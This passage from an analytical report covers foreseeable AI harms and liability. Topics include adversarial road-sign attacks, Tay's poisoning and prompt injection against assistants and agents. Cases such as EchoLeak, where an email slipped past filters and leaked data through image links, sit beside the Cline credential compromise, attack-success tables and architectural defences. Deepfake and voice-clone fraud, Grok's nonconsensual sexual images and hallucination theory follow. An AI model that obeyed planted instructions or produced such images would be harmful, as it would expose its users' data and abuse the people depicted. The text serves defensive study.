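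Researchers soon tested such attacks on commercial cars. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab used small stickers on the road surface to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the wrong lane. In 2020 McAfee, a security company, stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85, and the cars began to speed up under cruise control. Newer cameras from the same supplier did not misread the sign.

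Altering a road sign to mislead a car's image-recognition system is the most famous laboratory example of this failure mode, but there appears to be no public record of anyone causing a crash this way. The likely reasons include that vandals have easier options, such as removing the sign, and that there is little money in it. Where people do have a motive, they have repeatedly attacked image-recognition systems with cruder methods and caused a good deal of harm. After a gunman livestreamed the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, users re-edited the video to get it past Facebook's automated detection, and the company counted more than 800 visibly different versions.

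### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay adapted to its conversations and could repeat text that users dictated. Within hours, groups of users were sending it racist and sexist material. Tay's posts included praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

Two days later Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised, writing that the company had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse but "had made a critical oversight for this specific attack". He also mentioned Microsoft's earlier chatbot XiaoIce, which about 40 million people in China were using without such trouble.

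Microsoft may well have been surprised by "this specific attack", but it is more useful to describe the harm broadly, as strangers getting a public bot to post abuse by supplying the words themselves. That had happened 13 months earlier, when the website Gawker got an automated Coca-Cola campaign on Twitter to post passages from *Mein Kampf*. Research had also shown the danger of learning from strangers. In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed that someone who controlled 1% of a spam filter's training messages could make the filter useless. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, classes such attacks as poisoning, where the attacker corrupts what the model learns from, and separates them from evasion, where the attacker alters an input to a finished model.

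Microsoft could easily have removed Tay's repeating function, tried the bot on a small group first, or used one of the word filters that hobbyist makers of Twitter bots already shared. A word filter would have missed some of the worst posts, since a bot can endorse an atrocity in polite language. XiaoIce's record was evidence that a chatbot could behave well in public, but it came from a different country and different platforms.

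### Instructions and data in one stream

Large language models made crafted inputs much easier to produce. The attacker doesn't need a gradient, only ordinary sentences.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In an assistant that summarises email, for example, the software joins the developer's instructions and the text of each incoming message into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. If a message contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants it in an email, a web page or a document for somebody else's assistant to read.

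Developers mark where their instructions end and train models to give those instructions priority. This helps, but the marks are only more tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), illustrates this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) with a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model processes it as the same kind of text as the instructions, so it may follow the hidden line.

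SQL injection is an older confusion of the same sort. Websites use SQL to send commands to databases. If a library's website builds a command by pasting a visitor's search term into a template, a visitor who types the right punctuation can make part of the term run as a command, and so read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website first sends the template with a blank in it, and the database works out what the command does before it receives the search term, so whatever the visitor types can only fill the blank.

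This fix works because a database treats commands and values differently. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, and David C argues that defences that label the data, or train the model to ignore instructions inside it, are attempts to add one from outside. A developer also can't give the model only data, because the model has to read the email to summarise it.

### The warnings came before the products

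Preamble, an AI security company, says it privately told OpenAI about the flaw in May 2022. The flaw became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter and the programmer Simon Willison named it prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection. Willison immediately warned that the fix for SQL injection might not work for prompt injection.

In November 2022, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro tested direct prompt injection on small applications built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Their attacks made the model abandon its task in about 59% of attempts and reveal the developer's instructions in about 24%. The harm at that stage was mostly embarrassment, since these applications could only produce text.

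Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described the more serious, indirect form in February 2023. They showed that hidden text on a web page could make Microsoft's new Bing chatbot try to extract personal details from the person using it. They also built test assistants with access to email and showed that one incoming message could make an assistant send the attack on to everyone in its owner's address book. Willison described a similar danger in April, using the example of an imaginary assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email and forwards its owner's private messages.

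Companies released products of this kind almost immediately. Microsoft announced its Copilot assistant for Office, with access to a user's email and files, three weeks after the Greshake paper, and put it on general sale to businesses that November. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to the web and other services, and wrote in the announcement that its own testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent email. Google connected its chatbot to Gmail that September. Agents that operate a browser on the user's behalf followed in 2025.

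Official warnings also came early. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* covers an August 2023 notice in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned companies against building language models into other services, partly because of prompt injection. Few AI failure modes have such a complete record. By the end of 2023, a warning specific enough to be useful had been published, and the largest developers plainly had notice.

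They had reasons to go ahead. People wanted these assistants, and an assistant must be able to read email to be much use for handling it. For two years, almost everything the public knew about the flaw came from researchers rather than victims.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send someone an email, and the recipient didn't have to open it. When the recipient asked Copilot a question on a subject related to the email, Copilot would retrieve the email along with the company's files. Instructions in the email would make Copilot find the most sensitive information available and put it into the web address of an image. When the recipient's browser loaded the image, it sent the information to the attacker.

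Microsoft had several defenses in place, and the attack bypassed each one. A filter looked for prompt injections, but the email was worded as advice to its human reader. Copilot removed links to outside websites, but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but these included Microsoft services that could relay the request. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and disclosed it in June, rating it critical. It said no customer had been affected.

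The general route, from a stranger's message through the assistant to a web address that carries data out, was already well known, though nobody outside Aim Labs had predicted this exact chain. The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported leaks through images in Bing's chatbot in 2023. In January 2024 he reported to Microsoft a different leak in Copilot, which also began with a malicious email and ended with a link containing private data. Microsoft fixed that one by July 2024, a year before it published EchoLeak. A simple ban on live links and images in any answer that draws on an outsider's message would have prevented all three leaks. It would also have removed some useful links, which is presumably why Microsoft preferred to filter them.

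### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-documented harm so far affected users of Cline, a coding assistant. Its makers used an AI system to sort incoming bug reports and let it run commands. The researcher Adnan Khan found that a crafted report title could take control of that system and, through several further steps, expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan reported this privately on January 1, 2026, got no answer, and published it on February 9. Cline's makers fixed the vulnerability that day, but one credential still worked. On February 17 somebody used it to release an unauthorised version, which developers downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. That version only installed another AI agent, which was well known and legitimate, but it could have installed any other software.

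In this case the harm was about as foreseeable as a harm can be, because the developer had notice of almost the exact chain of events six weeks before it happened.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler has since found websites with hidden text meant to steer visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Neither report establishes how many people have lost money. Victims may not know what happened, since an agent that obeys a hidden instruction leaves much the same record as one that makes a bad purchase on its own.

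Researchers also keep finding new routes. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four teams that broke agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026, and traces all four attacks to one flaw. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Another planted an instruction in an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between tasks, so that the instruction could take effect long after the agent had read the malicious page.

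### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish measurements of how often such attacks succeed. Anthropic has published the most, which makes its models the easiest to criticise. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives late 2025 results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Against Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Some rival models failed in up to 92% of cases.

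The table shows later results for Anthropic's models. The February figures are from a VentureBeat article, the May figures are from a later one, and the September figures are from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report Anthropic published with the model. Screen control means the model operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

| Model and month (2026) | Task | Measure | No extra safeguards | With safeguards |
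|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Screen control | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, May | Browser | Successful attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Fable 5.1, September | Browser | Successful attempts | 2.64% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, September | Screen control | Successful attempts | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Fable 5.1, September | Coding, earlier attacker | Successful attempts | 9.26% | 2.05% |
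| Fable 5.1, September | Coding, stronger attacker | Successful attempts | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The models have clearly improved against known attacks, though the tests differ, so the rows don't form a single trend. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

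The last two rows show how much the success rate depends on the attacker, which is a reason for caution about all the other rows. Both used the same model and the same 40 coding tasks. The only change was that Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose sixfold. Even with safeguards on, the stronger attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, because the attacker trained on the same tasks it was tested on and had 200 tries at each, while a real attacker seldom knows the target so well and risks detection with every failure. That is a fair caveat about the 12.80%, but the low figures depend just as much on the choice of attacker.

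The same thing happened to Opus 5, an Anthropic model released shortly before. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent had failed in all 129 test scenarios and that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers. In September, the stronger coding attacker beat Opus 5 in all 40 tasks with safeguards on.

By 2018, image researchers had learned that published defences could fail against attacks designed specifically for them. That year Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks for each of nine new defences against adversarial images, and broke six completely and a seventh partly. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same to 12 defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic cites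 the 2025 paper when it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

Anthropic's September report also describes a failure that nobody seems to have planned for. When a separate safeguard flags a request as possible hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests and followed none of the injected instructions. The safeguard against hacking had therefore weakened the protection against injected instructions. Anthropic says it is working on this interaction. It has since released Fable 5.2, so these rates describe the previous version.

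OpenAI's figures, like Anthropic's, suggest that attacks are more dangerous when they arrive through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 than attacks typed directly into the chat, which the model resisted well.

Low rates are also less reassuring for attacks than for accidents. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and if each has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand will compromise about one person and a million about a thousand.

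### Whether it can be fixed

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anthropic calls preventing it one of its highest priorities and reports progress, but does not claim to have solved it. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models.

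David C agrees that a full fix may never come, and recommends designing around the flaw. The model is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone can trick into using powers they lack themselves, so the developer should limit those powers. One rule, which David C takes from an online exchange involving Willison, is that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open private files or send messages, because the stranger can't. Ordinary software should enforce the limit, since a model that an attacker has confused can't be relied on to restrain itself. David C also advises logging what the model does, and distrusts any product that claims to stop prompt injection, as well as lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can always reword.

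Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built a version of this in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second reads the untrusted material but can't take any action. Conventional software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that a stranger's text can't determine where a private file is sent. This is the closest known equivalent to a parameterised query. It protects the system, although the model itself can still be misled. The system completed 77% of a set of office-style tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. It suits tasks that the user can specify in advance, but it can't do much for a request like "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the actions are meant to depend on what the emails say.

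Government agencies are more cautious than the companies. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Giving an assistant access to a company's whole mail archive is hard to reconcile with this advice, which also covers agents that do harm without any attacker.

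After these statements, no developer of such an assistant can plausibly tell a court that prompt injection was unforeseeable. The European state-of-the-art defence would probably not help either, because it applies only to defects that nobody could have discovered. A lawsuit would depend on breach, particularly on whether the developer should have restricted what the assistant could do while reading text from strangers. The developer would answer that users wanted an assistant without those restrictions and that its attack success rates were the lowest available. A deployer that had ignored the agencies' advice might share the blame.

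Developers can take a long time to adopt even a known fix. Hackers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

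## Cloned voices, faces and bodies in fraud and abuse

This failure mode is the imitation of a real person without that person's consent. It includes cloned voices on the phone, faked faces on video calls, and sexual images of people who never posed for them. In voice-cloning fraud, the model does what its developer built it to do, which is to copy a real person's voice convincingly, whereas a prompt injection makes a model do something its developer didn't intend.

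### How software copies a person

In June 2018 Ye Jia and colleagues at Google published a design that could imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech, because it had learned from many speakers how voices differ. An encoder network turns the sample into a list of 256 numbers that describe the voice but not the words. A second network uses those numbers and any text to work out how strong each pitch should be at each moment, and a third turns the result into sound. To copy someone new, the user only needs a new sample. Jia and colleagues had trained the encoder to tell whether two recordings came from the same speaker, as a bank's voice-recognition system does, so research on recognising voices also helped people to forge them.

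Deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with neural networks, appeared in late 2017. The early software trained on many pictures of two people, say an actor and a politician. A shared encoder learned to capture pose and expression, and a separate decoder for each person learned to draw that person's face. Running the actor's video through the politician's decoder produced the politician's face with the actor's expressions. Newer software can do this during a live call using one photograph.

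"Nudification" software uses an image model trained on many pictures of unclothed people to replace the clothing in a photograph with an invented naked body that fits the pose and skin tone. Anyone who knows the victim will still recognise the face.

### Why the fraud works

People have long treated a familiar voice as proof of identity, which was sensible when few impostors could imitate one. Suppose that one in 100 urgent, secret payment requests in a chief executive's name is fraudulent, and that one impostor in 1,000 can pass for the chief executive on the phone. If an employee recognises the caller's voice, the chance that the request is fraudulent is about one in 100,000. If cloning lets half of all impostors pass, that chance rises to about one in 200, even though the employee is just as careful.

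Some banks had automated the process of verifying customers by voice. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank.

In March 2019, the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the firm paid. When the caller later asked for a second payment, the head of the firm noticed that the call came from an Austrian number and refused. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, is the source of the claim that the voice was synthetic, so this is probably, but not certainly, the first voice-cloning fraud on record.

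### The Arup fraud

Arup is an engineering and design firm based in London. In mid-January 2024, according to the South China Morning Post, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but then joined a video call with the financial officer and several other colleagues.

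Everyone else on the call was fake. Police told reporters the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Tech Monitor reports that Baron Chan, the senior officer on the case, believed they had downloaded the videos in advance and added fake voices. If so, the faces may not have responded to the employee. The fraudsters only needed to give instructions, and a junior employee is unlikely to interrupt several senior colleagues.

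Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. According to Dezeen, the employee discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters. The police received a report on January 29.

A call to headquarters eventually exposed the fraud. If the employee had made that call, on a known number, before the first transfer, the fraud would have failed however good the deepfake was. Arup could also have required a second person to approve large payments to new accounts. The police said they had never before seen a faked video conference in such a scheme, which partly excuses the employee. It excuses a large company less, because fraudsters have posed as executives by email for years, and the precautions are the same.

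### What the forecasts said

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It noted that most people can't mimic a voice realistically, but that companies were already selling software that could. According to the report, there was "no obvious reason" why the software's output could not become indistinguishable from real recordings unless someone designed a way to authenticate them. The report listed impersonation among the likely uses and suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video chat. The fraud on the energy firm came 13 months after the report, and the Arup fraud just under six years after it.

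The second forecast tried to rank the dangers. For Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, 31 people from universities, government and business met for two days in February 2019. Working in small groups, they sorted possible crimes on four scales:

- harm to victims and society
- profit to the criminal, including aims other than money
- achievability, or how feasible the crime would be
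- defeatability, scored so that crimes that are hard to stop rank higher

Each group placed the crimes on a grid with few spaces at the ends and many in the middle, so it had to decide which were really the worst. The researchers averaged and standardised the results, then gave each crime the lower of two sums:

score = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

Each crime's overall score is the lower of its two sums, so a crime that is easy to commit but does little damage doesn't rank high. For example, if fake product reviews scored +2 on the first sum and −1 on the second, they would get −1 overall. Audio and video impersonation ranked as the most concerning of 18 kinds of crime. It scored highly on all four scales, though less so on profit. The other five in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing (messages that trick a particular person into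 revealing information), attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

Participants gave a specific warning, describing criminals posing as somebody's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents. They doubted that software could detect fakes in the long term, and thought that people changing their behaviour might be the only effective defence. They were less accurate about targets, because they expected impersonation for money to work best against individuals, but the Arup fraud took more from one company than most such frauds could take from hundreds of people. The ranking had no separate category for sexual images, which were already the main use of deepfakes.

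### How much of the loss is due to AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints that mention AI. It recorded 22,364 of them out of about a million complaints, with reported losses of $893 million out of a total of $20.9 billion.

| Type of crime | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
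| Business email compromise (posing as an executive or supplier) | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating government | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

The 4.3% doesn't measure how much loss AI caused. A complaint counts as "AI related" if it mentions AI, which could include a fake investment scheme that merely advertised an AI trading robot. But victims who never realised that a voice or message was synthetic can't mention it, and the FBI thinks there are many of them. Even when the fraudster used AI, the victim might have lost the same money without it.

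Reported losses to cloned-voice "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, were much smaller, at just over $5 million, or about 0.02% of the total. The Arup fraud alone cost nearly as much as all the AI-related business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025.

Other figures don't establish how much AI contributed to fraud losses. In a 2026 complaint about the voice-cloning company Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America cites US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) data that put reported losses to all imposter scams at $3.5 billion, including scams that don't use AI. The federation also estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime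 is also about seven times the FBI's total. The $6.3 billion estimate therefore seems to adjust for unreported crime without adding evidence of what AI contributed.

### What developers and banks can do

A developer can require customers to prove that the person whose voice they want to clone has agreed. In early 2025, Consumer Reports, an American product-testing non-profit, checked six voice-cloning products using existing audio of one of its employees (IT Brew, 2025). Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the six lacked basic protections.

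| Product | What it required | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Ticking a box or a similar declaration | Anyone could lie |
| Resemble AI | Recording the voice live | Testers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Recording a specific consent statement | Harder to fake, except with a clone made elsewhere |

The details in the table come from NBC Miami. They also show a problem for careful developers, since a fraudster can use a clone from a product with weak checks to read the consent statement for a product with strong ones.

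In January 2023, soon after opening its product to the public, ElevenLabs acknowledged an increasing number of misuse cases and limited cloning to paying customers. A year later, an American political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, and researchers traced the audio to ElevenLabs' software. Biometric Update reports that the company has since added other safeguards, including a block on cloning the voices of hundreds of public figures. The block does not cover the voices of private individuals, such as a grandson whose voice is cloned to deceive his grandmother.

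A consent check takes an honest customer less than a minute. Some legitimate customers can't pass it, such as a person who has lost the ability to speak and wants a copy of their old voice. But a developer could handle such cases by hand, so they don't justify using only a tick-box for everyone.

OpenAI was more cautious. In March 2024 it described a model that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio, but gave it only to a small group of partners, who had to obtain consent. It also urged banks to stop using voices to authenticate customers. Withholding a model helps less when competitors sell something similar, though it may give banks time to change their procedures.

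Watermarks, hidden signals that mark audio or images as synthetic, help only if someone checks for them, and telephones don't have that check built in. Criminals can also use freely downloadable models that don't add watermarks. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that since December 2, 2026, the EU's marking rules have applied even to generative systems that were on the market before August. This should help platforms label fake videos more than it helps people answering calls.

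Banks can stop a fraud without detecting the fake, by delaying unusual payments or checking that the account name matches the intended recipient. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. The rule does not cover companies of Arup's size. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to look for suspicious payments.

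### Sexual images before Grok

Fake pornography was the first common use of deepfakes. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. All the people depicted on the pornographic sites it studied were women. In June of that year, the makers of DeepNude, an app that generated fake nude images from photographs of women, withdrew it within days of its becoming widely known. They said the probability of misuse was "too high". Developers of later image generators therefore had a published warning of this exact use.

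Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which merged with the social network X in March 2025. That May the news site 404 Media reported that users were replying to women's photographs on X and asking Grok to remove the women's clothes, and that Grok was posting altered pictures of them in bikinis or underwear. In August xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting. A reporter for *The Verge* who used it got a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. The Consumer Federation of America and other groups then asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate.

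xAI's own rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, so the company had clearly thought of this misuse. It had also seen reports that its product allowed something very close to it. Yet in late December 2025 X added a button that let users alter any picture on the platform with Grok, without asking the person who had posted it.

### What Grok produced and how xAI responded

Requests to undress people spread within days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has fought X in court, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The second figure is based on about 100 images in the sample, so it is fairly rough. The group's definition of sexualised images also included people in swimwear or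 underwear, and it did not depend on whether they had consented. Even if only a tenth of the three million were abusive, Grok would have posted 300,000 abusive images in those 11 days.

Musk wrote in early January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 9 X restricted image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, but people could still use Grok's separate app for free. On January 14 X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people in them did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests, which is good evidence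 that a safer design was feasible.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images on January 16. On January 26 the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of major new features before introducing them. The Commission can therefore ask what X did to anticipate the harm without having to show that a particular victim's injury was foreseeable.

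### The European ban

Laws against fake sexual images used to focus on the people who made or shared them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Other people may have copied the images by then.

The EU has added a rule for developers, a ban on nudification that took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

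Almost any general image model could produce such a picture if someone tried hard enough. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), developers can therefore sell a system if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The ban's effect will depend largely on what regulators consider adequate, and experience with prompt injection suggests that they should test safeguards against people trying to get round them. The ban may also not cover some of the pictures Grok made, since a picture of someone in a bikini doesn't necessarily show intimate parts or sexual activity.

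### Does the criminal break the chain?

Developers can argue that the harm came from a criminal's free choice rather than from their product. Lawyers call such a choice a superseding cause if it ends the responsibility of whoever acted earlier. The argument often works, because most sellers of ordinary products can't be expected to answer for every crime committed with them.

Blaming the criminal is a weak defence when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. England's Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. The American Law Institute's Second Restatement of Torts adopts the same principle. The reason to check consent before cloning a voice is that some customers will want to impersonate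 people, so a developer that skips the check can't easily call impersonation an unrelated event.

Whether a company knew about the danger also matters. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), teenagers broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords rejected the claim against the cinema's owner, which did not know that intruders had been lighting fires there. xAI could not claim similar ignorance about Grok after the reports of May and August 2025.

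Developers of voice-cloning tools have a better argument about causation. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters a year use one company's product, and 95% of them would switch to a competitor if it added a consent check. The check would still stop 50 of them and might well be worth its cost. But any single victim would probably have lost the money anyway, so the claim would fail the but-for test. If every developer can make this argument, none of them is liable, which is a good reason for regulators to require the same check from all of them. A victim also has to identify the tool to know which developer to sue, and the police accounts of the Arup fraud don't name the software.

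In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to hold gun manufacturers responsible for negligent marketing, partly because so many parties stood between them and the shootings. A company that sells voice software to millions of customers can make a similar argument. xAI would struggle to make it, because it ran the model, received each request, generated the picture and posted it from Grok's own account on its own network. It could have refused at any of those steps. A court can hold the company responsible even if it also holds the user responsible.

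In the United States, xAI might also rely on Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it is doubtful that this covers a picture xAI's own model created. The law is clearer in the EU, where the new Product Liability Directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a defective product and a third party's act together cause the damage. Where the directive applies, someone who suffers a recognised psychological injury from a fake sexual image could therefore claim against the developer of a defective system, but a company in Arup's position could not, because its loss would be purely financial.

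## Chatbots that state false things as fact

A chatbot can invent a court case, a refund rule or a criminal record without anyone attacking it or asking it to deceive. Researchers call a language model's plausible but false statements hallucinations. They usually read like true statements, so their wording gives the reader no reason to check them.

### Why a language model invents

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text which words are likely to come next. This often teaches it facts, because "The capital of France is" nearly always comes before "Paris". But if a fact appears in the text only once or not at all, the model may learn only the form of the answer, such as that a date follows "was born on", without learning the date itself.

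Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly researchers at OpenAI, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), also gives a mathematical argument for expecting such errors.

Kalai and colleagues start with a task easier than writing: sorting an equal mix of true and false statements. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help with the next one. If the model sorts unfamiliar birthdays with a 50% error rate, the same as guessing, it will get nearly all of them wrong when it writes.

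To estimate how many birthdays are unfamiliar, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, about 20% of further questions will concern people whose birthday the model never saw. The model will still produce a date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. So at least about 20% of its answers about birthdays should be wrong. The full result, which holds with 99% probability, is:

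error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training statements, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. If s is 20% and N is a billion, the second and third terms subtract only about one percentage point, which leaves 19%. If N is a million, they subtract 12 points, so the result is only informative for very large collections of text.

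The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time, and pretraining tends to make a model's probabilities match its training text similarly. The argument also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. Errors in the text, or several ways of writing a fact, would probably raise the error rate. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without an extra assumption about probabilities, the earlier bound no longer sets a meaningful limit once the training text is large enough compared with the statements it leaves out.

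A model that answers "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person makes none of these errors. It is badly calibrated, since the training text rarely contains that answer, but the poor calibration is harmless here. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database and a calculator and answered "I don't know" to everything else. A developer therefore can't use the 20% figure, which applies to a model fresh from pretraining, to show that errors in the finished product were unavoidable.

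### Tests that favour guessing

In the second stage, post-training, developers teach the model to be useful and accurate, and compare models on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. The first leaves the remaining 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses, gets three of the 30 right and scores 73, so it ranks higher despite stating 27 falsehoods. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score 46. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating in each question how confident the model should be before answering, and setting a penalty to match. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t) points, or nine points at 90%.

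This is a plausible account of why hallucination persists, but the paper reports no experiment in which new scoring rules made models more honest. Some errors also have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it processes text in chunks of several letters, while a related model that spells words out step by step counted correctly.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

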